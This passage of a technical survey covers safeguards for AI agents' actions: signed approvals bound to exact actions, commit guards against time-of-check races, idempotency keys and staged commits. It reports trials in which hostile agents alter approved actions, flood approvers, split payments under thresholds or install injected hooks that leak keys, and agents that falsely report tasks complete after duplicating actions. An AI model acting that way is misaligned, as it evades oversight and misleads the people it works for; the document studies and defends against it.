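None of the ten runtimes produced a record that a third party could verify, according to the researchers' reading of the programming interfaces. Most stored an approval as an unsigned value in the saved run, which is weak evidence of approval if the agent or another program could have written it. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual draft published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would standardize a receipt that the approver signs for one exact action. Others could check the receipt without relying on the company that runs the agent. The IETF has not adopted the draft as a standard.

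The audit covers each runtime's documented approval feature. A team can close several gaps by storing each approval with an expiry and a one-time number, and by letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. The researchers wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them, so the audit doesn't cover these products.

A team that binds approvals to exact actions can still leave gaps. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a project for the TYPO3 website software, describes two defects in the project's agent feature. One interface used a digest to check that the user was approving the step they had reviewed, but a second interface returned no digest. Also, if the system failed to save an approval, it logged a warning and carried on, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. The developers decided that the system should fail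 closed, refusing the action if it cannot store the approval.

### What the trials found

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with eight other designs in 27,108 scripted trials. Seven lacked at least one of ASU's protections, and the eighth was ASU without the agent's explanation on the card. They also replayed 609 pairs of a task and a planted instruction from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. A compromised agent tried to cause an effect the user had not asked for, and the researchers judged success by what happened to the simulated resources. The approver was a program with an assumed error rate or, in a separate test, a language model, and no people took part.

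The results were clearest for effect binding. After the approver had agreed, some attacks changed the action, reused the approval or extended it to a new recipient. These attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session. ASU stopped all of them, which follows from its design because it executes only the stored action.

The benefit of the trusted card depends much more on the approver. When the agent described the user's task but requested something else, 54% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an approver who saw the agent's description. With the trusted card, 3% succeeded, all through effects that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The simulated approver in this comparison checked every field against the task, which the researchers consider better than any person would do. An approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever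 it was visible let 54% of the attacks through even with the card. Removing the explanation lowered this to 5%.

Showing the approver only part of the action was also risky. In one design, the approver saw only the payee and the amount, as in a bank transfer, although the gateway still bound the approval to every argument. With an honest description and a simulated approver that sometimes missed differences, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when the card showed the full action.

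Fifteen language models from nine vendors judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. With the card, their catch rate rose from 30% to 98%. Every model improved, including the weakest, which went from 13% to 90%. The models were least reliable when a wrong value looked plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They caught 88% of these attacks with the card.

The models never refused a harmless request when they saw only the description. With the card, they refused 16% of harmless requests, but in 88 of those 103 refusals they cited dummy text that the researchers had used in place of real messages and files. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. A company should still expect some harmless requests to be blocked, because a card that shows more gives an approver more to object to.

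Using a second device brought no measurable benefit in the tests. The researchers also tried showing the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. This version matched ASU in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted ones, and the other three differed only because ASU offered reusable approvals. The design of the tests partly explains this result, because they never let an attacker take over the computer's screen. A phone is worth adding if the agent might alter what that screen shows, or if the company later has to prove to someone else what the user approved.

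An agent could still get harmful requests approved by sending many of them. In this test, the agent could make up to 30 harmful requests in one session, and without limits at least one always got through. ASU allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but at least one harmful request still got past the simulated approver 45% to 60% of the time. Each request that reaches a person is another chance for a mistake, and approval fatigue can make a mistake more likely.

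All of these agents were hostile, so the trials don't show how often an honest but mistaken agent would get a wrong action approved. But an honest mistake can give the approver the same kind of false description as a forgery. If the agent confuses two volumes and describes the one it meant to delete, the card will show that the description doesn't match the action.

### Payments and Microsoft's toolkit

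Two published designs already bind approvals to actions. One is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which covers purchases by agents. Google designed it with mistaken agents in mind as well as dishonest ones. One question in AP2's overview is how a merchant can know that an agent's request reflects what the user wants rather than an error or hallucination.

In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant sends the shopping agent a signed checkout, which sets out the purchase. The agent prepares two documents for the user to sign. The Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Both contain a digest of the checkout, so if the merchant changes the price, the user's signatures don't cover the new checkout. The user signs on a "trusted surface", which must not use a language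 model for any communication or processing. The merchant and the payment processor return receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence of what each party saw.

Mandates have to remain verifiable because other systems may need to check them days or months later. UCP, the commerce protocol that AP2 is designed to work with, therefore requires a standard form for them.

Microsoft's design, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, applies to any kind of action. The project accepted the architecture decision record describing it, ADR 0030, in June 2026. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* defines "accepted" to mean that developers have implemented the decision. The design computes a digest of the whole action, uses up each approval at execution, and refuses the action if any check fails. It also doesn't let a language model's output substitute for human approval.

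Kodathala and colleagues tested both designs and found effect binding sound in each. The designs differ more in what they leave to others:

| | AP2 | Microsoft's ADR 0030 | ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one approval covers | One checkout, or limits for a later one | One action | One action, or a limited set of similar ones |
| Approver's signature | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who displays the action | A trusted surface | The application that uses the toolkit | The gateway |
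| Limits on floods of requests | Not tested | Left to the application | Yes, but only partly effective |

AP2's sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look identical to the user. The specification calls for a trusted surface, but each company that adopts AP2 has to build one that displays the identifier or something equally reliable.

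The researchers opened 50 pending requests in Microsoft's implementation without reaching a limit. They also found that software in another programming language would compute a different digest for some decimal numbers. Such a mismatch causes a refusal, which blocks legitimate work but doesn't allow anything harmful. A storage company that already uses the toolkit could adopt ADR 0030 for its deletions but would have to build the card and the limits itself.

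### Approvals that cover more than one action

Approving every action takes a user's attention, so many systems let users approve similar actions in advance. But a single mistaken approval then permits every later action it covers.

Payment law contains several such exceptions. The European Commission lets a bank skip the full procedure when the payee is on a list the payer has created, though adding someone to the list requires the procedure. Regular payments of the same amount to the same payee require it only when the payer sets up, changes or starts the series. Online payments of up to €30 can skip it as long as earlier payments since the last full procedure total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Each exception fixes some details of the payment and limits how much the others can vary.

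ASU similarly lets a user who approves a card tick "allow similar". The gateway then builds a grant from the approved action. The grant can allow any amount up to a cap and any free text up to a set length, but the recipient, account, file path and web address must match the approved action. It applies to one tool in one session, expires, and limits the number of uses and the total amount. The phone signs the grant together with the action, so the agent cannot widen it later.

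In the trials, the value of offering grants depended on how carefully the approver read. In the attack, an agent tried to use a grant for status emails to email a new recipient. With a simulated approver that read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference, offering grants lowered the attack's success rate from 0.20 to 0.00. With a careless approver, which approved without reading 30% of the time, it raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70, because a single unread approval also allowed every later action the grant covered. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. The trials could not show how much attention grants save, because no AgentDojo task repeats a similar action.

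AP2 needs reusable authority for purchases made while the user is away. The user signs an "open" mandate that sets limits on the purchase, and the agent later signs a specific mandate within them. The open mandate names the agent's key, so no other agent can use it, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still allows the agent to finish. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection. The shopping agent's side is responsible for following this rule, and a mistaken belief there that a purchase failed could lead to a second purchase. The companies that verify mandates should therefore keep their own record of each use and add up the spending. Kodathala and colleagues found that two payments can each pass the budget check but together exceed the budget if nobody stores the earlier amount.

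An agent can also avoid approval by splitting a large action into pieces that each fall below the approval threshold. In the trials, this always worked when the policy checked each payment separately, but never when the gateway also capped the total over ten minutes. Once the agent reached that cap, it needed a new approval, even if it already held a grant.

For the storage company, a reusable approval suits snapshots, because the engineer can cap their cost and delete unneeded ones. It doesn't suit deletions, because the only field worth leaving open is the volume, and choosing the wrong one could destroy the customer orders. To delete twenty volumes, the company can use another rule from European payments, which allows one code to authorize a batch if the code is specific to the total amount and the named payees. The engineer would approve one card listing all twenty volumes, and adding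 vol-17 to the list afterwards would change the digest.

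## Checking the state of the world at the moment of the write

Suppose the engineer approves deleting twenty idle test volumes at 10:00, and the agent starts deleting them at 10:20. At 10:15, a team attaches one of them, vol-18, to a new service. The approval still names vol-18 and the agent's grant still covers it, so *Approved* and *Granted* both hold. Only *StateFits* can prevent the deletion of vol-18, and only if the system evaluates it after 10:15.

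### Why a second look leaves a gap

At 10:20 the monitor could query the storage service to check whether any machine is using vol-18, and send a deletion request if none is. If the team attaches the volume between those two requests, the monitor deletes a volume in use, even though the result of the check was correct at the time. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Checking again closer to the deletion makes the race less likely but can't rule it out, because another program can still act between the last check and the deletion.

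Agents make these races more likely because they take time to reason, and sometimes wait for a person, between reading a fact and acting on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark that need at least two tool calls. They judged that 56 of them included a step that relied on data read earlier, which could have changed since.

One of their defenses merged two such calls into a single tool, so that the model no longer ran between them. This cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Another program can still write something in that gap unless the service treats the two calls as one operation. They also tried to recognize risky pairs of calls from the tools' descriptions. Because the descriptions don't show what the user asked for, this caught only 14% of the risky sequences the agent planned, so a builder does better to protect the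 write itself.

### Making the write conditional

Databases have always had to handle several programs changing the same data. One solution is a lock, which stops other programs from using a record until the lock's holder has finished. That works when the holder needs a millisecond, but a lock held while an agent thinks or an engineer is away would block other people's work.

In 1981 Kung and Robinson described an alternative, optimistic concurrency control, in which a program reads and computes without locking anything. When the program is ready to commit its change (make it durable or visible to others), the system checks whether anything the program read has changed. If so, the system rejects the change and the program starts again. The check and the write form one indivisible (atomic) step, so no other program can act between them.

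The same idea is available in many everyday tools:

- Compare-and-swap is an operation that writes a new value only if the current value is the one the program expects.
- Web servers can give each version of a resource a tag. A client sends the tag back in a header called If-Match, and the server refuses the update if the tag is out of date.
- Databases accept conditional writes, in which the command includes the condition.

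For vol-18, a conditional write could look like this:

`UPDATE volumes SET deleted = true WHERE id = 'vol-18' AND attached_to IS NULL`

If a machine has attached the volume, no record satisfies the condition and the command changes nothing. The condition is a commit guard, meaning that the system evaluates it against the authoritative state as it applies the effect. If $s_0$ is the state when the agent read its facts and $s_1$ is the state when the write takes place, the design rule requires $P(u, s_1)$ to hold. A separate check before the write shows only that $P$ held at some moment between the read and the write.

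### Three guards and one snapshot

A guard that refuses too readily will block a lot of harmless work, because most changes to a record have nothing to do with whether an action is safe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three guards that differ in which changes they react to:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Epoch guard:} \quad & \text{epoch}(s_1) = \text{epoch}(s_0) \\
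\text{Version guard:} \quad & \text{version}_r(s_1) = \text{version}_r(s_0) \\
\text{Predicate guard:} \quad & P(u, s_1)
\end{aligned}$$

The epoch is a counter for the whole system, so the epoch guard blocks the write if anything has changed. The version guard blocks it if the record $r$ has changed since the agent read it. The predicate guard tests whether the action is safe now, regardless of what has changed.

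In their example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot of some data, which makes it the official copy. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that policy allows the promotion. The record is at version 17. Promotion is safe if these three facts still hold and the data are intact. Here is how each guard responds to a change that arrives just before the write:

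| Change | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation; the record moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit updates a counter in the record, which moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| A program writes a monitoring note elsewhere; the record stays at version 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Only the first change makes the promotion unsafe. The epoch guard's other two blocks and the version guard's one block are benign blocks, meaning they stop a promotion that would have been safe.

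### What the tests found

Zheng and colleagues implemented sixteen operations in PostgreSQL, including restarting a job, deleting a file that nothing refers to and granting someone a role. In the main test, a second program made its change at the worst possible moment, which was between the check and the write if the guard left a gap there. They ran 3,520 trials of each guard, and a separate program used the database's log to determine whether each resulting write was safe.

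| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Blocked, harmless changes only | Safe completions, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write directly | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

A harmful change occurred in 1,600 of the 3,520 trials (45.5%). Checking first therefore failed every time the harmful change came between the check and the write, the same result as not checking. The 80% also reflects the mix of cases, since four out of five harmless changes touched the record the agent had read. The figures show how each guard behaves when a given change occurs, and a company whose records change for other reasons would see different rates. The predicate guard's safe-completion rate was only 74.4% because many of the harmful cases left no safe action to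 take.

A second test let the competing programs write at random times. Checking first did much better in this test, with at most 0.2% unsafe writes, because the gap between the check and the write lasted well under a millisecond. Direct writes, based on what the agent had read 0.3 seconds earlier, were unsafe in up to 66.0% of attempts. A late check is therefore much safer than no check, and the remaining risk depends on how often things change and whether anyone can deliberately time a change. When sixteen programs were writing and 70% of their changes were harmless, the predicate guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the epoch guard 3.5%, which makes the epoch guard hardly usable on a busy system.

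All of the guards were fast. In the forced races, the predicate guard took a median of 0.19 milliseconds and the version guard took 0.10. Zheng and colleagues also tried locking the record only during the final check and write. This took 0.52 milliseconds and safely completed 89.8% of trials, because a harmful change had to wait until the agent's write finished.

These tests did not measure how the version and predicate guards differ when an agent misreads a record. A version guard only detects whether the record has changed since the agent read it. If the storage service's record lists vol-17 as holding customer orders but the agent mistakes it for a test volume, the version is unchanged and the guard allows the deletion. The predicate guard checks the record itself, so it satisfies the design rule however the agent interpreted the record.

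### Who supplies the version number

A version guard compares a record's current version with the version the agent saw, so the system has to keep track of which version the agent saw. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B). Each proposal included the model's output for the record's expected version. They ran the same proposals through two version guards. The guard that used the model's version number let unsafe writes through on 4.9% of decisions. The guard that used the version number the runtime recorded when it fetched the record let none through.

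The errors came from models that copied the number wrongly. Suppose the record is at version 17 and the model writes 18. If the snapshot then fails validation, the record moves to version 18, so the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number correctly and had almost no such failures.

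A better model would reduce the problem, but the fix takes no extra work. A version number supplied by the agent is only a claim, like the field confirm=true, so the monitor should take the number from its own record. If an engineer has approved the action, the monitor should compare the current version with the one trusted code used to generate the engineer's card. Any later change to vol-18 would then void the approval, even if the agent has since reread vol-18's record.

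### Why the agent's confidence doesn't help

A monitor that checked only the actions an agent was unsure about would miss many unsafe ones, because an agent can be just as confident when its information is out of date. Zheng and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its proposal. Confidence distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as a coin toss, and 87% of proposals fell into the highest of ten confidence bands. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did no better.

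This is to be expected, since the model couldn't see the change. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves the general point that if two situations look identical to an agent but require different actions, no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right action. Heng tested this with OpenAI's model gpt-6-sol, which had to work out the current state of a setting from a log of 60 changes. With the last event hidden, three answers were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 of 40 tasks right, whether it reasoned briefly or at length. When one sentence supplied the missing fact, it got all 40 right.

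### What the safety condition leaves out

The predicate guard did best in the main test because its conditions covered every harmful change there. Zheng and colleagues then removed or corrupted individual conditions. Without the policy condition, the guard allowed every action for which permission had been withdrawn. It did the same when it read the policy from a cached copy, the shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Without the condition on the record's status, it allowed 81.2% of the actions based on an outdated status. Removing the check that the data were intact made no difference, but only because another condition caught the same cases.

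They also tried five dangers that the original conditions did not mention:

- Someone has promoted a newer snapshot of the same data.
- The approval for granting a role has expired.
- Another program has started replacing the same credential.
- A new job refers to the file that the agent is about to delete.
- The quota of workers for a job has run out.

The predicate guard allowed all five in every trial. The epoch and version guards blocked the first three, which changed the record the agent had read, but allowed the last two, which changed other tables. For an ordinary update, the predicate guard's better completion rate probably outweighs this weakness. For deleting a volume, the storage company should require both an unchanged version and a true predicate. The predicate check catches a record that the agent misread, and the version check catches some changes that nobody thought to include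 in the predicate. If a harmless change blocks the deletion, the volume only has to be checked again, and the deletion isn't urgent.

Adding the missing condition is harder when the fact is in another table. Zheng and colleagues extended the deletion command so that it also looked for references to the file. This worked if the reference already existed when the command started. If another program was adding a reference at that moment, the command worked from a view of the database that did not yet include it, and deleted the file in all 100 trials. Making both programs lock the file's record first solved the problem, because the deletion then had to wait, looked for references afterwards and found the new one. This took 2.31 milliseconds instead of 2.10. It protects the file only if every program that adds references takes the same lock. In the storage company's case, the code that attaches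 a volume must take the same lock as the code that deletes one.

A predicate can also be true when the agent has relied on outdated information. Heng changed a fact in a simulated phone company's records after a customer-service agent had read it but before the agent acted on it. A guard that tested three policy rules against the current records allowed the action in all 10 runs, because the rules still permitted it. A guard that also checked whether anything the agent had read was out of date stopped the action in all 10. Heng argues that for a language model this check must cover every record that entered the context and influenced the proposal, which is much more than the record the action changes. A builder can shorten that list by having the monitor fill in amounts and addresses from trusted records at the moment of the write, as *Trident* does with account numbers.

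### When the facts are in different systems

The conditional write protects only facts that the storage service holds. The grant and the approval are in the monitor's records, so the conditional write doesn't check them. If an administrator revokes the agent's grant just after the monitor has checked it, the deletion still goes ahead. Zheng and colleagues included this arrangement, with the permission check in one system and the write in another, and 9.1% of all trials ended in an unsafe write.

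*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with a refund. An agent proposes to refund £80 when the limit is £100, and waits for approval. The refund is still justified if the limit drops to £90, but not if it drops to £50. The limit is in a policy record and the refund changes an order record, so changing the limit doesn't change the order's version. When Lyu and colleagues lowered the limit between the check and the write, checking only the order's version let the refund through 100 times out of 100. When the write also had to match the policy's version, the database refused it every time. If the service can't check the policy's version, they recommend that the system refuse any irreversible action that depends on the policy.

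The ATR system keeps a list of the conditions that justify each pending action and, when something changes, retests only the conditions that the change could affect. In 210,000 runs of 15 scripted cases, it allowed no unsafe action and kept all 84,000 actions that were still justified after a change. A guard that started over after any version change discarded all 84,000. The list has to be complete, though. When the one link that mattered was deleted from it in 5% of cases, about 5% of the unsafe actions went through.

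Several agents can also exceed a shared limit without changing the same record. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each request a transfer of one credit, from different accounts. Both requests pass the budget check and both transfers go ahead, so the team has spent 11. A version guard on the accounts would not detect a conflict. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, treats the budget as something that both transfers change, and allows only one. With 256 competing transfers and room for 50, MasuGate allowed exactly 50, while checking the budget first and transferring afterwards allowed about 80.

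Peng and Wu also ran a scripted purchasing test, without language models, on Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit kept its own record of each agent's daily costs, and no agent exceeded its daily limit. But it checked team budgets and stock levels before the database write, and some of those checks were out of date by the time of the write. It completed an average of 71.6 purchases per run, of which 59.0 were valid. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6, all valid.

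### Facts that change while an approver decides

An approval can take minutes or hours, and other work continues in the meantime. Peng and Wu compared three ways of dealing with this:

| Method | What happens to the approval | What happens to competing work |
|---|---|---|
| Check again once the approver has answered | Any competing action that gets there first can invalidate it | Goes ahead |
| Hold the relevant facts until the approver answers | Stays valid | Waits, and may then fail |
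| Reserve what the action needs | Stays valid | The system refuses it at once if it needs the same thing |

All three methods are safe. But in Peng and Wu's tests, a competing action always came before the approval, so under the first method every approval was useless by the time it arrived. Holding and reserving kept every approval usable but slowed unrelated work when many requests were pending. With 64 teams, 18.0% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait under the first method, 7.5% with holds and 12.4% with reservations.

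For vol-18, a reservation would mark the volume "deletion pending" when the engineer receives the card, and the service would refuse new attachments until the engineer decides. But if the agent mistakes vol-17 for a test volume, the reservation could stop the order system from reattaching it after a restart, before anyone has approved the deletion. The reservation is itself an effect, so it needs a grant, a time limit and a check beforehand that the volume is idle.

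### How agents respond to a blocked write

A guard that blocks a write usually tells the agent so, and the agent then decides what to do. Zheng and colleagues took cases in which a harmful change had made the action unsafe, and varied what four small models learned after the block:

| What the agent learned | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, plus a fresh read from a copy that could be out of date | 48.2% |
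| The version had changed, plus the authoritative state | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, plus the authoritative state | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The models differed widely. Llama-3.2-3B tried again after 96.5% of blocks with the least informative message and after 4.6% with the most informative one.

A predicate guard refuses these retries as long as the condition is false, so they waste time but do no damage. With only a version guard, they can be dangerous. When the agent rereads the failed snapshot, the runtime records version 18 as the version the agent saw, so the second attempt matches and the guard allows it. In effect, the decision depends on the agent's beliefs again. For actions that can't be undone, a builder who relies on a version guard to catch unlisted dangers should therefore send a changed record back to the approver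 instead of letting the agent reread it and continue.

### Web pages that change before the click

Many agents work through a browser or a desktop, as a person would. They take a screenshot or read the page's structure, decide what to do and then click or type. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between looking and acting on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A click can't include a condition such as "only if the price is still $500", and a browser has no general way to freeze a page while the agent decides.

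*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites that changed while the agent was deciding. In one case, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price was $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked. In another, a subscription offer appeared where the link to an article had been.

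All ten agents failed whenever a price or stock level changed or a code expired. Seven also failed whenever the layout changed. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) were immune to layout changes because they refer to a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. If the button disappears, their click fails harmlessly. This doesn't protect them when the button stays the same but the price beside it changes.

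Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the agents. It records every relevant change to the page's content or layout while the agent is planning. If there has been a change, the monitor cancels the action just before the click and alerts the user. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the monitor, but in none with it, over ten runs of each case. Telling the agent to watch for changes had no measurable effect.

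The monitor leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between its last check and the click, down from the roughly ten seconds that planning took. In 2,000 further trials, Jiang and colleagues timed a change to land in that gap as best an attacker could, and succeeded five times. That rate is low for a single click, but an agent that makes thousands of purchases will eventually hit the gap by chance. The monitor is also close to an epoch guard for the page, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rotating advertisements and similar updates can trigger it needlessly. Their tests measured failures and delay, not how much ordinary browsing it would interrupt.

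Su and colleagues' NightWatch system is more selective. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters continuously monitors the screen and checks fixed conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent is about to press is still there. Fixed rules then interrupt the agent's reasoning or cancel its pending action. On a set of web tasks with changing pages, this raised a large model's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. On OSWorld, success stayed about the same and wasted time fell by 53%. NightWatch makes agents more efficient, but it doesn't guarantee that a click is safe, because a model's reading of a screenshot is a less reliable basis for blocking an action than a database record.

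Another option is to update the action to match the current state. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had an agent click a moving balloon. At higher speeds, the agent missed every time when it aimed at the position it had first seen. When software moved the click to the balloon's latest position just before sending it, the click hit every time, even though the model took just as long. Correcting a position is safe if the target is still the same thing. Correcting a price or a recipient this way would change the action itself, so an approval for the old action would no longer cover it.

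Numbering the agent's observations of a page does not replace a real version number for the page. *Nexus* (2026) ties each browser action to a recorded observation and rejects the action if a newer observation exists. In a small test with two attempts per condition, this stopped the outdated actions. But when the page changed and no new observation was recorded, the old one was still the latest, so the action went through both times.

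Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers should let an agent submit a click with a condition, and carry it out only if the condition holds at that instant. This would test only what the page displays, and in their ticket example the price was out of date on the purchase page too. The shop has the real price, so if it accepts orders through an interface that includes the price the buyer agreed to, it can refuse an order at any other price, as AP2's signed checkout does. For purchases, deletions and other actions that matter, builders should prefer such an interface wherever the service offers one, and keep the browser for actions whose failure would do little harm.

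## Staging effects and committing them

A guard on a single write protects only that write, and most tasks involve several. Suppose the storage agent's cleanup has four steps: take snapshots of twenty test volumes, delete the volumes, remove them from the inventory page, and email the finance manager a report of the savings. If the agent sends the report early and the storage service then refuses half of the deletions, every check has worked, but the finance manager has a report of savings the company never made.

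Staging holds an agent's effects in a private copy or a queue until the system commits or discards them. This lets the system evaluate a task's effects together and leaves time to discover the agent's mistakes before they reach anyone.

### Prepare, validate, then commit or abort

A transaction is a group of effects of which either all or none should take place. The program that manages it, the transaction coordinator, first prepares the effects by placing each one in the copy or the queue, so nothing outside changes yet. It then validates the group against the authoritative record. If validation succeeds, it commits the effects; otherwise it aborts and discards them. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines a transaction for agents in much the same way, but adds that the system must compensate for any effect it can't discard.

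In the design rule's terms, the coordinator evaluates $P(U, s)$ for a set of actions $U = \{u_1, \dots, u_n\}$. The set can break rules that no single action in it breaks, such as a limit on how many volumes one task may delete.

Committing is harder when the effects belong to different services. Jim Gray described the standard solution, two-phase commit, in 1978. Suppose the company wants to delete vol-18 and stop paying for it, which involves the storage service and the billing service. In the first phase, the coordinator asks both services to prepare. Before answering yes, a service must save enough information to complete or cancel its change later, even after a crash. The coordinator decides to commit only if both services answer yes. In the second phase, it records its decision and sends it to both services.

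A service that has answered yes must wait for the decision, and it may have to keep its data locked if the coordinator crashes. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a system for planning with several agents, rejected two-phase commit because of this blocking and the extra coordination. A more basic obstacle for most agents is that the services they use have no prepare step. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a transaction system for agents' tools, notes that ordinary web interfaces and mail servers lack one. No software placed in front of such services can guarantee that two irreversible effects both happen or both fail. If the first of two emails goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only stop and record which one it sent.

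Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a looser method in 1987 for transactions that last too long to hold locks. In a saga, each step $T_i$ commits immediately and has a matching compensation $C_i$, a later action that offsets it. If step $T_j$ fails, the coordinator runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_{j-1},\ T_j \text{ fails},\ C_{j-1},\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

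For example, if an agent books a hotel and a train and then can't get a flight, the coordinator cancels the train and then the hotel. No service has to wait for the others, but people outside can see and act on the bookings before the coordinator cancels them.

### Retrying when the outcome is unknown

A coordinator can't choose the right compensations unless it knows which steps took effect. When a payment request times out, the service may have rejected or completed it, or may still be working on it. An agent that mistakes a completed payment for a failed one will pay twice, and the opposite mistake will leave the bill unpaid.

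Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether agents performed every action exactly once, as instructed, in 25,930 runs with nine models. The test environment simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and produced twelve kinds of fault. If the service had completed the request but the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before trying again and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. If the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

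Li proved that no amount of checking solves the second problem. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent cannot distinguish it from one that has disappeared. To finish the task when the request has disappeared, the agent must send it again. It will therefore also resend a request that is only delayed, and the action will happen twice. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, which few services do.

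An idempotency key lets a service prevent duplicates when a caller retries a request. The caller attaches a unique key to the request and reuses it for every retry. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the caller can safely retry until it gets a reply. When Li made every service accept keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates occurred because an agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it before retrying. When software outside the model attached the keys, agents completed 99% of tasks with no duplicate.

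The monitor should therefore create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{content},\ \text{time interval})$$

With this formula, the key changes if the agent rewords an email before retrying, or if the retry falls in the next interval. It is safer to generate one key when the monitor registers an action and to store it with that action. The monitor can then retry the action without consulting the agent. If the agent proposes the same payment again as a new action, that action gets a new key but also needs a new approval.

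All of this requires the service to support keys. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a caller's own log can't replace a duplicate check at the service. Without that check, the monitor has to query the service, wait, or ask a person. It shouldn't ask the agent, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

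### Which effects can wait

Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS sorts effects by how a monitor can hold them. Applied to the storage company, the three kinds look like this:

| Kind of effect | How the monitor holds it | What the agent sees meanwhile | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stageable: a change to data that the system can copy | Applies it to a private copy | The changed copy | Editing the inventory page |
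| Stallable: a request whose answer the agent doesn't need yet | Keeps it in a queue | A stand-in reply, such as "accepted" | Emailing the savings report |
| Blocking: a request whose answer the agent needs to continue | Can't hold it, so decides before sending | Nothing until the decision | Looking up a price on an outside website |

Whether an action is stallable or blocking depends on the task. Deleting vol-18 is stallable if the agent only has to report the deletion, but blocking if the agent needs the freed space for its next step. A blocking request can do harm even if it only fetches information, because its web address might contain a password.

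Atomix runs an action immediately if a compensation exists for it, and queues irreversible actions, such as emails and bank transfers, until the transaction commits. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails from tasks that later aborted, none of which should have been sent. A saga sent 400, because no compensation can unsend an email. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state and running it again sent 200. Atomix sent none, and like the other methods it delivered all 500 emails from tasks that committed.

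The result depends on labeling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails. The builder therefore has to assign the labels, and the agent must not be able to change them. The correct label for some actions also changes over time. For instance, a company may be able to cancel a refund only until the bank settles it.

### KAIROS: deferring a decision until there is more evidence

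A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide as soon as the agent requests it. Hempel and colleagues give an example in which deciding then is too early. An agent setting up a code project reads an online guide with instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. But this guide comes from an attacker, and the hook will send the user's private key to an outside address.

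KAIROS writes the hook to a private copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send the key. The monitor refuses that request, and the attempt is evidence that the hook should be discarded too.

The agent runs in a virtual machine that has three channels to the outside: the project folder, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task and receives the answer. File changes go into a separate layer on top of the real folder. A proxy decrypts network traffic and can hold requests. Confinement here consists of three guarantees:

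1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

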